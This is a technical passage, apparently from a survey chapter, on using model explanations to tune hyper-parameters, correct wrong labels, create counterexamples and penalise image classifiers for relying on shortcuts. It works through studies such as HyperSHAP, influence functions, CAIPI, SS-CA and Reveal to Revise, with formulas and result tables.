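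Such agents can misinterpret even metrics. *LLMZero* (2026) reports that the latest language models often misread the metrics and settings of reinforcement learning. They confused a limit on how far one update may change the model with a limit on the length of its replies. The researchers had to add written descriptions of the metrics to the prompt. A heatmap has no such description, so an agent may find it at least as hard to interpret.

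*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoExplore, a system that uses explanations to help design image classifiers. In each cycle, language-model agents propose an architecture, write the code, train the network and analyse the result. One agent examines misclassified images together with attention maps, which show the parts of each image that the network weighted most. Other agents examine the accuracy and loss curves, the differences from the previous architecture, and the causes of failed runs. The system combines their findings into hypotheses about what would improve the network and uses these to design the next one.

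On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best of the five starting architectures scored 81.2%. After 50 iterations, the system had found one that scored 94.11%. The main baselines, which were versions of the system with one component removed, all levelled off well below this score. One of them lacked the feedback agents, which removed the analysis of the loss curves and architectures as well as the attention maps. The experiment therefore shows that feedback helped, but not whether the attention maps contributed.

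Koo and colleagues also checked how often a hypothesis correctly predicted whether a change would raise or lower accuracy. Hypotheses with a confidence of at least 0.75 were right in 80% of 30 cases, compared with 58% of 24 cases for those between 0.25 and 0.5. The confidence came from the results of earlier experiments, so this supports learning from trials, not specifically reading explanations. The best network was based on the hypothesis that a few learned vectors summarising the whole image would make the network less dependent on texture. Three experiments supported this hypothesis and two contradicted it.

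### Explaining the search instead of the model

Some methods explain a hyper-parameter search by showing how much each setting contributes to the model's score. They can show that the learning rate matters a great deal. Heatmaps explain the model itself, so they can show things these methods can't, such as that the model relies on the sky in an image.

Many of these methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. If the players join one at a time, the Shapley value of player i is the average amount the result rises when i joins, taken over all possible orders. SHAP, a common feature attribution method, treats the parts of an input as the players. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) treats the hyper-parameters as the players and the model's validation score as the result.

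Let ν(S) be the best score a developer can reach by tuning only the hyper-parameters in a set S and leaving the others at their defaults. The effect that belongs to S itself, after removing the effects of its smaller subsets, is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · ν(L), summed over all subsets L of S

and the Shapley value divides each of these effects equally among the hyper-parameters involved:

φ(i) = Σ m(S) / |S|, summed over all sets S that contain i

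Here is an invented example with the learning rate and the momentum, which controls how much of each training step carries over into the next:

| Tuned | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 80% |
| Learning rate only | 88% |
| Momentum only | 86% |
| Both | 89% |

From a baseline score of 80, tuning the learning rate alone adds 8 points and tuning the momentum alone adds 6, but tuning both adds only 9. The interaction is 89 − 88 − 86 + 80 = −5. Splitting it equally between the two hyper-parameters gives 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 points for the learning rate and 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 for the momentum, which add up to the total gain of 9. The negative interaction means the two are partly interchangeable.

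Wever and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model. In one tuned configuration, most of the improvement came from the learning rate. When they considered what tuning could achieve in general, momentum was equally important, and its interaction with the learning rate was negative, so the search could have gained about as much by tuning momentum instead.

Such scores can help a developer decide which hyper-parameters to tune. Wever and colleagues ran searches over only the two hyper-parameters that either HyperSHAP or an older method, functional ANOVA, ranked as most important. The searches using HyperSHAP's pair did better, but this doesn't show that explaining first is better than searching straight away. Computing the scores requires many evaluated settings, or a model that predicts the results. In a search with about 6,000 evaluations, the search program's internal model identified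 the most important hyper-parameters early but needed many more evaluations to learn the interactions. Wever and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how to use the explanations within the search.

HyperSHAP's results also depend on which score it divides among the settings. If the validation images contain a shortcut, a setting that helps the model exploit it will look valuable. If a developer used accuracy on birds without sky behind them, the same calculation would show which settings reduce the reliance on sky. This would connect the fault seen in the heatmap to particular settings, but it would require training many versions.

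In *MetaLLMix*, Bal-Ghaoui and Tiouti (2025) had a small language model use explanations of earlier training runs to recommend one configuration for a new dataset. They recorded runs on medical images, calculated SHAP values for the settings, and gave the model a summary along with eight similar past runs. They compared this method with 20 trials each of random search and Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next trial. MetaLLMix matched or beat both in accuracy on five of eight datasets. It produced its recommendations in about 10 seconds, while the other methods took between half an hour and five hours.

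The comparison is less favourable than it looks. The 10 seconds exclude the time spent on past training runs. Bal-Ghaoui and Tiouti tried nine language models and reported the best result for each dataset, though accuracy on chest scans ranged from 45% to 92% across the models. The best accuracy and the shortest time often came from different models. For the Alzheimer's dataset, they report 92% accuracy and 12.79 seconds, but the language model that took 12.79 seconds recommended a configuration that scored 77%.

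They didn't test the system without the SHAP values either. On the Alzheimer's dataset, the SHAP summary favoured two architectures, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet50. The three most accurate recommendations all used a third, EfficientNetB5, and the only one that used EfficientNetB0 was the least accurate. Other settings differed too, so this doesn't prove that the SHAP values were unhelpful, but it gives little reason to think they produced the result.

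### A fair comparison with ordinary search

To test whether explanations help to choose settings, researchers need to compare a search that uses them with one that doesn't, giving both the same compute and number of trials. Both searches should start from the same defaults and cover the same options. The time spent producing and interpreting explanations should count towards the budget. Accuracy varies with the random seed, so researchers should repeat both searches. If an agent chooses the settings, researchers should also run it with the same metrics but without the explanations, because its general knowledge might account for any gain.

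*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examines a language-model adviser that seemed to find good settings quickly for models of tabular data. Most of its advantage came from the default configuration it started with. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points in cross-validation and nothing measurable on held-out data. Ordinary search from the same default caught up with the adviser within a few evaluations and then overtook it.

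*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares methods for tuning a small language model with a fixed amount of compute. When all methods chose from the same set of options, two standard search algorithms consistently beat the language-model agents. Letting the agents edit the training code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A hybrid of a language model and a classical algorithm did best. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) finds that architecture search can produce better designs when it relies less on the language model. Stronger models have appeared since, and these studies tested agents in general, not explanations. Still, they show that ordinary search is hard to beat, and that explanations may be more useful for narrowing a search than for replacing it.

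Diagnosis can still be worthwhile when the fault is specific. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) tests an agent that diagnoses planted faults in vision models and repairs them by editing the weights. For two of the five faults in an object detector, the agent restored essentially all the lost performance in every run, while a baseline that tried repairs without a diagnosis restored none. Overall, however, the agent and a fixed script each repaired 7 of 15 faulty detectors. The script's writers knew the types of fault in advance, unlike the agent, so a developer who knows which faults to expect may need only such a script.

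When a model might learn a shortcut, the choice of validation data matters as much as the number of search trials, because more trials won't help if the validation images contain the shortcut. An explanation can reveal the shortcut, and the developer can then collect images without it. But an ordinary search can use those images too, so the explanation may add nothing more once the developer knows about the shortcut.

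## Repairing the training data and retraining

Tuning a model does little good if its training data contain many wrong labels or a strong shortcut. The developer then has to change the data and retrain. Explanations can guide this in three ways:

| Repair | Input | Operation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting labels | A trained model and its training data | Rank the examples by influence and have a person check the top of the list | The same examples with some labels corrected | Unusual examples with correct labels also rank high |
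| Adding counterexamples | A prediction, its explanation, and the features that a user calls irrelevant | Copy the example with those features randomised | The old data plus the copies | The copies repeat any other shortcut in the example |
| Automatic augmentation | Labelled images and the current model | Find regions whose removal flips the prediction, and replace them | The old images plus the altered ones | The replaced regions may contain the object itself |

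### Correcting labels

Heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues flipped training labels. Influence functions are better suited than heatmaps to finding wrong labels because they explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that influenced it.

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it and retrain, but a dataset of 50,000 examples would need 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the effect from a single trained model, using a technique from statistics. The influence of a training example z on the loss (a measure of error) for a test example t is

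I(z, t) = − ∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) and ∇L(t) are the gradients of the loss on each example with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. In words, giving z slightly more weight moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on z. H⁻¹ adjusts this movement for how strongly the other training examples resist it, and the formula measures how the movement changes the loss on t. If I(z, t) is positive, more weight on z makes the prediction for t worse. Deleting z from a set of n examples changes its weight by −1/n, so it changes the loss on t by about −I(z, t)/n.

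The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single minimum, and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally don't meet these conditions, so Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. For a neural network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86. That network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

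To find wrong labels, Koh and Liang measured each example's influence on its own loss, called self-influence, which needs no test data. For logistic regression, the formula reduces to a score of size

(1 − p)² · xᵀH⁻¹x

where x is the input and p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The first factor is large when the model thinks the label is unlikely. For example, it is 0.81 for an email marked "ordinary" that the model considers 10% likely to be ordinary, and 0.01 for one it considers 90% likely. The second factor is large when the input is unusual.

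Koh and Liang tested this on a spam filter trained on 4,147 emails. They flipped 10% of the training labels at random, trained the model, and simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects any wrong label. They repeated the test 40 times with different flipped labels. The simulated person repaired the data with fewer checks in this order than in a random order or in order of highest loss. The comparison with loss matters more, because a developer can rank examples by loss without computing any explanation. Koh and Liang plotted the gap but did not state its size.

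*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports a similar test on handwritten digits. The labels of 10% of the examples were randomised, and checking the 20% ranked highest by a closely related score found over 80% of the wrong labels. At least 40% of the checked examples therefore had a wrong label, compared with about 10% in a random sample.

A person still has to check each example, because a high score doesn't prove that the label is wrong. In another of Koh and Liang's experiments, a model predicted whether patients would return to hospital. The researchers removed 20 of the 24 children from its training data, and three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Their labels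 were correct, so the right repair was to add more children rather than change the labels.

### How reliable the rankings are

Recent tests show that influence can find wrong labels under favourable conditions. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a small network to tell handwritten fours from nines after relabelling 20% of the nines as fours. They scored each training image by its average influence on the test images that the model got wrong. One threshold flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones. In a second test, they relabelled as negative 20% of the chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs. The wrong labels again tended to score higher, but they were harder to separate from the correct ones.

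The digit result probably overstates what a developer would achieve. Jørgensen and colleagues chose a network that was especially sensitive to wrong labels, and they could see which threshold worked because they had added the errors themselves. Their method also relies on correct test labels, because a wrong test label can make a correctly labeled training example look harmful.

Training involves randomness, so rankings also depend on chance. *f-INE* (2025) accounts for this when estimating influence. With 20% of digit labels wrong, its ranking outperformed plain influence functions by 3.83% on average and TRAK, a faster related method, by 13.85%. It was no better than TracIn, an older method that compares the gradients of two examples at several points during training and doesn't need H.

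The settings of the influence method can matter even more. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tested several methods by training 50 models on random parts of the data and checking how well the influence scores predicted the models' outputs. One setting is λ, a small number that the developer adds to the diagonal of H to make it invertible. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the quality score of one version of influence functions. The best settings also differed between datasets. Computing influence after five passes through the training data worked best for a digit classifier but poorly for a photo classifier.

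Tuning these settings takes a lot of computation because each quality score requires retraining many models. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose λ from a single trained model, and it worked well in most of their tests. But their score measures how well a method predicts the effects of retraining, not how well it finds wrong labels. A developer who only wants to find wrong labels could use less computation by flipping a few labels on purpose and checking whether the method ranks those examples near the top.

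All the label tests above used random errors, which are probably the easiest kind to find. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that correct examples usually have low self-influence because the rest of the data support them. Systematic errors may also have low self-influence because they support one another, as when an annotator gives every scan of a rare condition the same wrong label.

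### Counterexamples from a user's corrections

Correcting labels doesn't remove a shortcut, since every label may already be right. The developer needs new examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe CAIPI, a method that makes such examples from a user's corrections:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
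2. Choose an unlabelled example, usually one the model is unsure about.
3. Predict its label and explain the prediction, for instance with LIME.
4. Show the user the example, the prediction and the explanation.
5. If the prediction is wrong, ask for the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, ask which highlighted features are irrelevant. If both are right, ask for nothing.
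6. For each irrelevant feature, make c copies of the example. Randomise the feature in each copy, or replace it with another value, and keep the label.
7. Add the example and its copies to the training data, and retrain.
8. Repeat until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose that a model correctly assigns a short post to "atheism", but LIME highlights "Posting" and the user marks it as irrelevant. With c = 3, the system might add these copies:

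| | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Posting: no evidence for any god. Dave | atheism |
| Copy 1 | Garden: no evidence for any god. Dave | atheism |
| Copy 2 | Seven: no evidence for any god. Dave | atheism |
| Copy 3 | Window: no evidence for any god. Dave | atheism |

The atheism label now occurs both with and without "Posting". If 20 of the 40 atheism posts in the training data contained "Posting" and the user corrected all 20, adding the 60 copies without the word would reduce the share of atheism posts that contain it from 50% to 20%. "Posting" would be a weaker cue, but every post that contains it would still be about atheism. To remove the association, the system would also need posts about Christianity that contain "Posting".

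The copies cause a second problem because "Dave" now appears in four atheism posts instead of one. If Dave writes often, the model may start to rely on his name, as the newsgroups classifier did with prolific posters. The user can catch this in a further round only if they see a post where his name affects the prediction.

Teso and Kersting explain why the copies work using a linear classifier, which scores an input x as w · x. Such a classifier may be trained to keep all examples at least a set distance (the margin) from the boundary between the classes. Suppose that two copies differ only in feature j and both lie exactly at that distance. They must then have the same score:

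w · x₁ = w · x₂, so w_j · (x₁ⱼ − x₂ⱼ) = 0

Since the two values of feature j differ, its weight w_j must be zero. Copies further from the boundary don't impose this condition, so in practice the repair may be incomplete.

Their main test used small pictures of clothing. The researchers added a grey patch to a corner of each training picture, with a shade that depended on the type of clothing. In the test pictures, the shade was random. A neural network trained on these pictures scored only 48%. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomly shaded patch raised this to 82%, and with more copies the network exceeded the 85% achieved by a method that penalises the model for relying on the patch. The copies work well here because a random shade can appear with any type of clothing, which directly contradicts the link between shade and type.

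A second test shows that the effect of corrections depends on the type of model. Teso and Kersting made small coloured images that satisfied both of two rules or neither, so the labels did not distinguish the right rule from the other. After corrections, a classifier that favours using few features moved towards the chosen rule. Corrections had little effect on a similar classifier that spreads its weights over many features, because it could keep using both rules.

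In these tests, the researchers simulated a user who spotted every irrelevant feature and made no mistakes, and in the clothing test they corrected every training picture. Real users would miss some features and wrongly reject others. Teso and Kersting suggest giving unreliable corrections less weight. They ran LIME ten times per example and kept the features it selected most often to reduce the noise in its explanations. They also advise hiding the explanations in the first few rounds, since a barely trained model can produce misleading ones.

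### Automatic augmentation with SS-CA

CAIPI needs a person to say which features are irrelevant. In *Did Models Sufficient Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove this step with subset-selected counterfactual augmentation (SS-CA). They are concerned that a model may recognise an object by a single feature and fail when that feature is missing, even though a person could still recognise the object from the rest of the picture.

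For a picture of a robin, SS-CA works as follows. It first finds the class that the model considers most likely after "robin", say "heron". It then divides the picture into regions and searches for a small set S whose removal changes the prediction to "heron". At each step it adds the region that most increases

λ₁ · [h(rest) + 1 − h(S)] + λ₂ · [1 − r(rest) + r(S)]

where h and r are the model's confidence in "heron" and "robin", S is the picture with only the chosen regions visible, and "rest" is the picture without them. The score is high when the chosen regions look like a robin by themselves and the remainder looks like a heron. The search stops when the confidence in "heron" passes a threshold or the set reaches its maximum size.

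SS-CA then fills the chosen regions with pieces of background from other photographs. It keeps an altered picture only if the search made the model confident enough in the wrong class. It labels the pictures it keeps "robin" and trains on them along with the originals.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They also measured accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of objects, and ImageNet-S, which contains sketches. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

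| Network | Training | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Conventional | 89.50 | 60.94 | 57.56 |
| CLIP | SS-CA | 91.14 | 62.59 | 59.07 |
| ViT | Conventional | 93.45 | 53.15 | 47.81 |
| ViT | SS-CA | 93.82 | 54.94 | 49.71 |
| ResNet-101 | Conventional | 91.33 | 50.13 | 45.76 |
| ResNet-101 | SS-CA | 91.95 | 51.22 | 46.45 |

SS-CA's gains range from 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points. Two earlier methods that also use explanations in training gained at most 0.33 points on ImageNet-100. SS-CA also scored higher on TinyImageNet, which has low-resolution pictures in 200 classes, and on the full 1,000-class ImageNet-1k. The gain on ImageNet-1k was only 0.63 points, and the scores come without margins of error.

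Some evidence suggests that the choice of explanation matters. When Chen and colleagues chose the regions with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose to 90.04%. When they adapted Grad-CAM to look for regions that change the prediction, accuracy fell to 89.14%, below conventional training, so hiding parts of a picture doesn't always help. But the experiments don't include a version that replaces the same amount of each picture at random, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the explanations and how much from training on partly hidden objects.

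A later version of the paper reports much larger gains. Accuracy is 77.14% on ImageNet-1k, up from 72.07% in the first version, and 49.67% on ImageNet-R, up from 31.89%, although the baseline scores are nearly the same. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to now filling the regions with a blend of a blurred version of the picture, a low-detail version and the average colour. They argued for natural backgrounds in the first version, but in the later one they say that these distort the picture's meaning. They also now keep only altered pictures that the model still classifies correctly. These changes alone seem unlikely to explain a rise of almost 18 points on ImageNet-R, so the smaller gains are the safer estimate until another group repeats the experiment.

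SS-CA doesn't distinguish shortcuts from real evidence, so it may replace the lake behind a swan or the swan's neck. Replacing the neck trains the model to use other parts of the bird, which may be useful but doesn't fix a shortcut. If the replaced regions cover most of the bird, the altered picture has the wrong label. The method is therefore better for making a model less dependent on any single feature than for removing a particular fault a developer has found.

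### When many small fixes make a worse model

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, citing Wu and colleagues (2019), warn that fixing one prediction at a time can make a model worse. This warning applies to each of these repairs.

Suppose a classifier calls a favourable film review negative because it contains the word "dark". The user deletes "dark" from the training data, and the retrained classifier labels the review correctly. But among 2,000 other reviews, the change corrects 12 predictions and makes 20 others wrong. The repair looks successful to the user, but the classifier now gets eight fewer of these reviews right. If ten such fixes have the same effect and the effects add up, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points.

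One remedy is to show people explanations for a group of predictions, such as all the favourable reviews that the classifier labels negative. A user might then notice that "dark" is a problem only in reviews of thrillers. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggested this in 2021 but knew of no debugging study that had tried it. The developer can also test every fix on a broad set of examples and keep it only if overall accuracy does not fall.

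If a developer tests every fix on the same examples, some useless fixes will look good by chance. Suppose a useless fix changes the outcome for 50 of 1,000 test examples, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. The number of correct predictions will then typically rise or fall by about seven (the square root of 50). If the developer tries 20 such fixes and keeps the best one, it will on average get about 13 more predictions right, an apparent gain of 1.3 percentage points. The gain would disappear on new examples.

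In each round, the developer therefore needs one held-out dataset for choosing among the fixes and another, still unused, for measuring the result. Once the second dataset has influenced a decision, it can help choose fixes in later rounds but can no longer measure the result without bias. The need for new data makes repeated repair more expensive, especially when a doctor or another expert has to label it.

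Repairing the training data can make the test data unsuitable for evaluating the new version, and developers can easily miss this. Jørgensen and colleagues rank training images by their influence on misclassified test images. If a developer corrects labels from that ranking, the new version should be tested on different images, because the repair targeted those errors. Koh and Liang avoided this problem by using self-influence. Randomised copies can also overlap with the test data when the inputs are very small, so Teso and Kersting discarded every copy that also appeared in the test set.

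## Penalising a model for using the wrong evidence

A developer can change the loss that training minimises instead of changing the training data. The usual method adds a penalty that grows when the model's explanations highlight evidence a person has marked as irrelevant. In Teso and Kersting's clothing test, such a penalty worked about as well as adding randomised copies of the pictures. These penalties are a form of explanation-guided learning, which also includes methods that use human rationales to alter the model's inputs. A penalty on explanations can only repair the model if the explanations reflect what the model does, and experiments since 2019 have found that they often don't.

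### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the best-known penalty. For each training example n, a person supplies a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = − Σ y_nk · log p_nk + λ₁ · Σ ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk )² + λ₂ · Σ θ_i²

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards correct answers. Here y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k. The second term penalises the model for relying on irrelevant features. It measures how much the sum of the log-probabilities over all classes changes when feature d changes slightly. The mask removes the relevant features from the penalty, and squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. The third term is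 a standard regulariser that keeps the model's parameters θ small.

The penalty discourages using wrong evidence but doesn't reward using right evidence. Ross and colleagues chose this because a good model can have small gradients even for relevant features when its predictions are confident, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

The developer also has to choose λ₁, the strength of the penalty. Validation accuracy is a poor guide if the validation data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are of similar size. In their test, changing λ₁ by a factor of ten in either direction made little difference, but with a far larger λ₁ the model did no better than random guessing.

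They tested the loss on handwritten digits with the kind of grey corner patch that Teso and Kersting later used in their clothing test. An ordinary network scored 55% on test images with randomly shaded patches, compared with 96% when trained and tested on digits without patches. A network penalised for using the patches also scored 96%. In another test, they attached measurements of iris flowers to unrelated data on breast cancer, so that both predicted the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but hardly affected a network penalised for using them.

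The loss works even when only some examples have masks. Ross and colleagues tested this on small coloured pictures that could be classified by either of two rules. They made a network switch rules by supplying masks for about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included some of them.

### A smaller penalty with the same weight

A two-class logistic classifier shows how the penalty can fall while the model still relies on the artefact. Suppose that it predicts a disease from an X-ray with probability

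p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w · x + b

and that feature j is the brightness of a hospital tag, with weight w_j = 2. The gradient of log p is (1 − p) · w_j and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −p · w_j, so the penalised gradient is their sum:

(1 − 2p) · w_j

The table gives the squared penalty for several predictions. The last column shows a variant Ross and colleagues also tried, which uses only the log-probability of the predicted class.

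| Probability p | Weight on the tag | Penalised gradient | Squared penalty | Squared penalty, predicted class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | −1.96 | 3.84 | 0.0004 |
| 0.9 | 2 | −1.6 | 2.56 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 2 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At p = 0.5, brightening the tag by one unit would add 2 to s and raise the probability of disease from 50% to 88%. Yet the penalty is zero at that point, and a heatmap of this gradient would show no reliance on the tag. The variant has the opposite weakness, since it is almost zero when the model is confident.

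Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the weight, as the developer intends, or by making the model less confident. If a patient has the disease, moving p from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the cross-entropy from 0.11 to 0.69. With λ₁ = 1, the same change lowers the penalty by 2.56, so the total loss falls. A logistic classifier can reduce the penalty this way only to a limited extent, because it has one weight for all patients and would have to become unsure about everyone.

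A neural network has more freedom, because its gradient can differ from one input to the next. Its prediction could stay the same when the tag is darkened slightly but change when the tag is removed. The gradient for the tag's pixels would then be close to zero at every training image. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients are only a linear approximation of the model near one input. Whether real training produces such networks has to be tested, and a developer can't test it by looking at the same gradients that the loss penalised.

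### An early success with plant images

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the penalty to a real scientific problem. They had 2,410 hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. The images showed small discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. A neural network separated the two groups with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group), which seemed too good for such a difficult task.

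Heatmaps showed that the network often identified infected leaves from the agar, the nutrient gel on which the discs lay. The agar did reflect light differently under infected leaves, but this cue was useless outside the laboratory. A plant biologist decided that the network should never rely on the background, so the researchers masked everything except the leaf. They also moved the penalty from the pixels to the network's last convolutional layer, where each value summarises a larger region of the image.

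After retraining, the heatmaps covered the leaf, and for infected leaves they often picked out the spots. Accuracy fell to 95%. This was to be expected, because the test images still contained the agar cue. The researchers had no images without it, so they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour:

| Test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
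| Average colour of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The revised network did better with both replacement colours, which is evidence that its behaviour changed as well as its heatmaps. The size of the improvement is less certain, since it was 6 points with one colour and 32 with the other. Some of the larger gain may come from extra errors the ordinary network made because the background was unlike any in its training data.

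The repair was less successful on ordinary colour versions of the same images. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 but could not make the network trained on colour images ignore the background completely. They explain that the hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths that the colour images lack. A penalty can discourage a model from using the wrong evidence, but the model then needs good enough evidence to use instead.

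They chose λ₁ by looking at the heatmaps. This is reasonable when every available image contains the confounder, but it selects the model whose explanations look best, which may not be the one that relies least on the background.

### Reveal to Revise

The plant biologist could use one simple rule for every mask. Masks are harder to make when the artefact is a ruler or a band-aid that can appear anywhere in a photograph. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, automate much of this work in a procedure with five steps:

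1. **Find a weakness.** Group the model's heatmaps with SpRAy, or use concept relevance propagation (CRP), which shows the image regions that matter most to a single internal feature. A person looks for groups or features that have nothing to do with the task.
2. **Label and locate the artefact.** Collect the images in the suspicious group, or those most relevant to the suspicious feature. Train a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer from those of other images. This gives a direction h, called a concept activation vector, which Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, define as the normal to the boundary between the two groups. Multiply each activation a by the matching entry of h and pass the result back to the pixels with LRP. The resulting heatmap shows the artefact, and a threshold turns it into a mask.
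3. **Correct the model**, using either the masks or the direction h.
4. **Evaluate it again.** Paste the artefact onto clean test images and measure accuracy on these "poisoned" images. Also measure the share of the heatmap that falls on the artefact.
5. **Repeat** until the first step finds nothing new.

Pahde and colleagues compare four corrections. The first is the penalty of Ross and colleagues in an adapted form, which measures how closely the gradient of the predicted class's score overlaps with the mask. The second, CDEP, also uses the mask but estimates importance by passing the image forwards through the network. If β(M) is the estimated contribution of the artefact and β(R) that of the rest of the image, it penalises

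e^β(M) / (e^β(M) + e^β(R))

The other two corrections don't penalise explanations. They shift the activations along the artefact's direction:

a′ = a + γ · h

In a-ClArC, the developer sets γ so that the later layers process every image as if it contained the artefact, and then fine-tunes the model. The artefact no longer distinguishes one class from another, so the model has to use other evidence. In p-ClArC, the developer instead shifts every image towards the average for images without the artefact. This happens at prediction time and needs no retraining.

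The researchers tested the corrections on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions and 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, with three network architectures. They found that the skin models used band-aids, rulers and pen marks. The hand models, which estimated age, used the letter "L" that radiologists place beside a left hand. Because all hands in the dataset are scaled to a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand. The researchers found this shortcut with CRP but not with SpRAy.

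They also planted an artefact of their own, a line of text in 10% of the melanoma photographs. The results for this text, in per cent, include some striking disagreements between the heatmaps and the predictions:

| Network | Correction | Heatmap share on the text | Accuracy, poisoned images | Accuracy, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.3 | 19.1 | 86.9 |
| VGG-16 | Gradient penalty | 12.0 | 32.4 | 85.4 |
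| VGG-16 | a-ClArC | 75.5 | 21.0 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 37.6 | 35.6 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Gradient penalty | 16.9 | 75.7 | 84.8 |
| ResNet-18 | a-ClArC | 38.4 | 45.3 | 88.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 63.9 | 30.2 | 90.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Gradient penalty | 24.6 | 65.9 | 89.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | a-ClArC | 65.6 | 79.4 | 87.3 |

In VGG-16, the gradient penalty removed most of the text from the heatmap, but the text still misled the network on two thirds of the poisoned images. In EfficientNet-B0, a-ClArC raised accuracy on the poisoned images by 49 points, while the heatmap highlighted the text slightly more than before. Pahde and colleagues suggest that a-ClArC encourages a network to develop other strategies without directly discouraging it from using the artefact. They attribute VGG-16's failure to the strength of the artefact's signal and to fine-tuning only the last layers.

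The gradient penalty gave the most consistent results, and on ResNet-18 it clearly changed both the heatmap and the behaviour. The gains on real artefacts were much smaller. For band-aids, it raised accuracy on poisoned images by 2.9 points in VGG-16 and 0.3 in ResNet-18, but did not raise it in EfficientNet-B0. Band-aids misled the original networks far less often than the planted text did, so there was less to repair. A pasted band-aid may also cover part of the lesion, which would lower accuracy even if the model ignored the band-aid.

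Pahde and colleagues demonstrated the full cycle by correcting VGG-16 for pen marks, then band-aids, then rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network wouldn't relearn an old shortcut. The share of the heatmap on band-aids fell from 45.5% to 15.7%, and the share on rulers fell from 24.2% to 8.5%. Accuracy on the poisoned images rose by about 3 points in both cases, and accuracy on the original images stayed at about 80%. No new shortcuts appeared, but they warn that some might if a developer retrained more of the network.

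The automatic masks save labour, but the procedure uses them both to train the model and to measure how much of the fault remains. If a mask misses part of the artefact, both the penalty and the final heatmap measurement will miss it too. A developer should therefore check some of the masks by hand.

### Three planted shortcuts and four tests

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured how often better explanations come with better behaviour. They made each picture by placing an item of clothing at a random position on a photograph, and trained networks to name the item from ten classes. A control version of the dataset had no shortcut. Each of the other versions had one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background photograph, or a colour tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80%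 or 95% of the training pictures.

They trained two networks, a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer that had already learned from a large photo collection. Because the researchers had built the pictures themselves, they had an exact mask of the clothing. They used it in four ways, each of which adds one term to the loss:

| Objective | Added term | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Cross-entropy on the clothing alone, with the rest of the picture replaced by the average colour | Teaches the network to recognise the item without its surroundings |
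| Uncertainty | Distance between the network's output and equal probabilities when the clothing is hidden | Discourages confident guesses from the surroundings |
| Invariance | Share of the attribution that falls outside the clothing | Penalises wrong evidence in the explanation |
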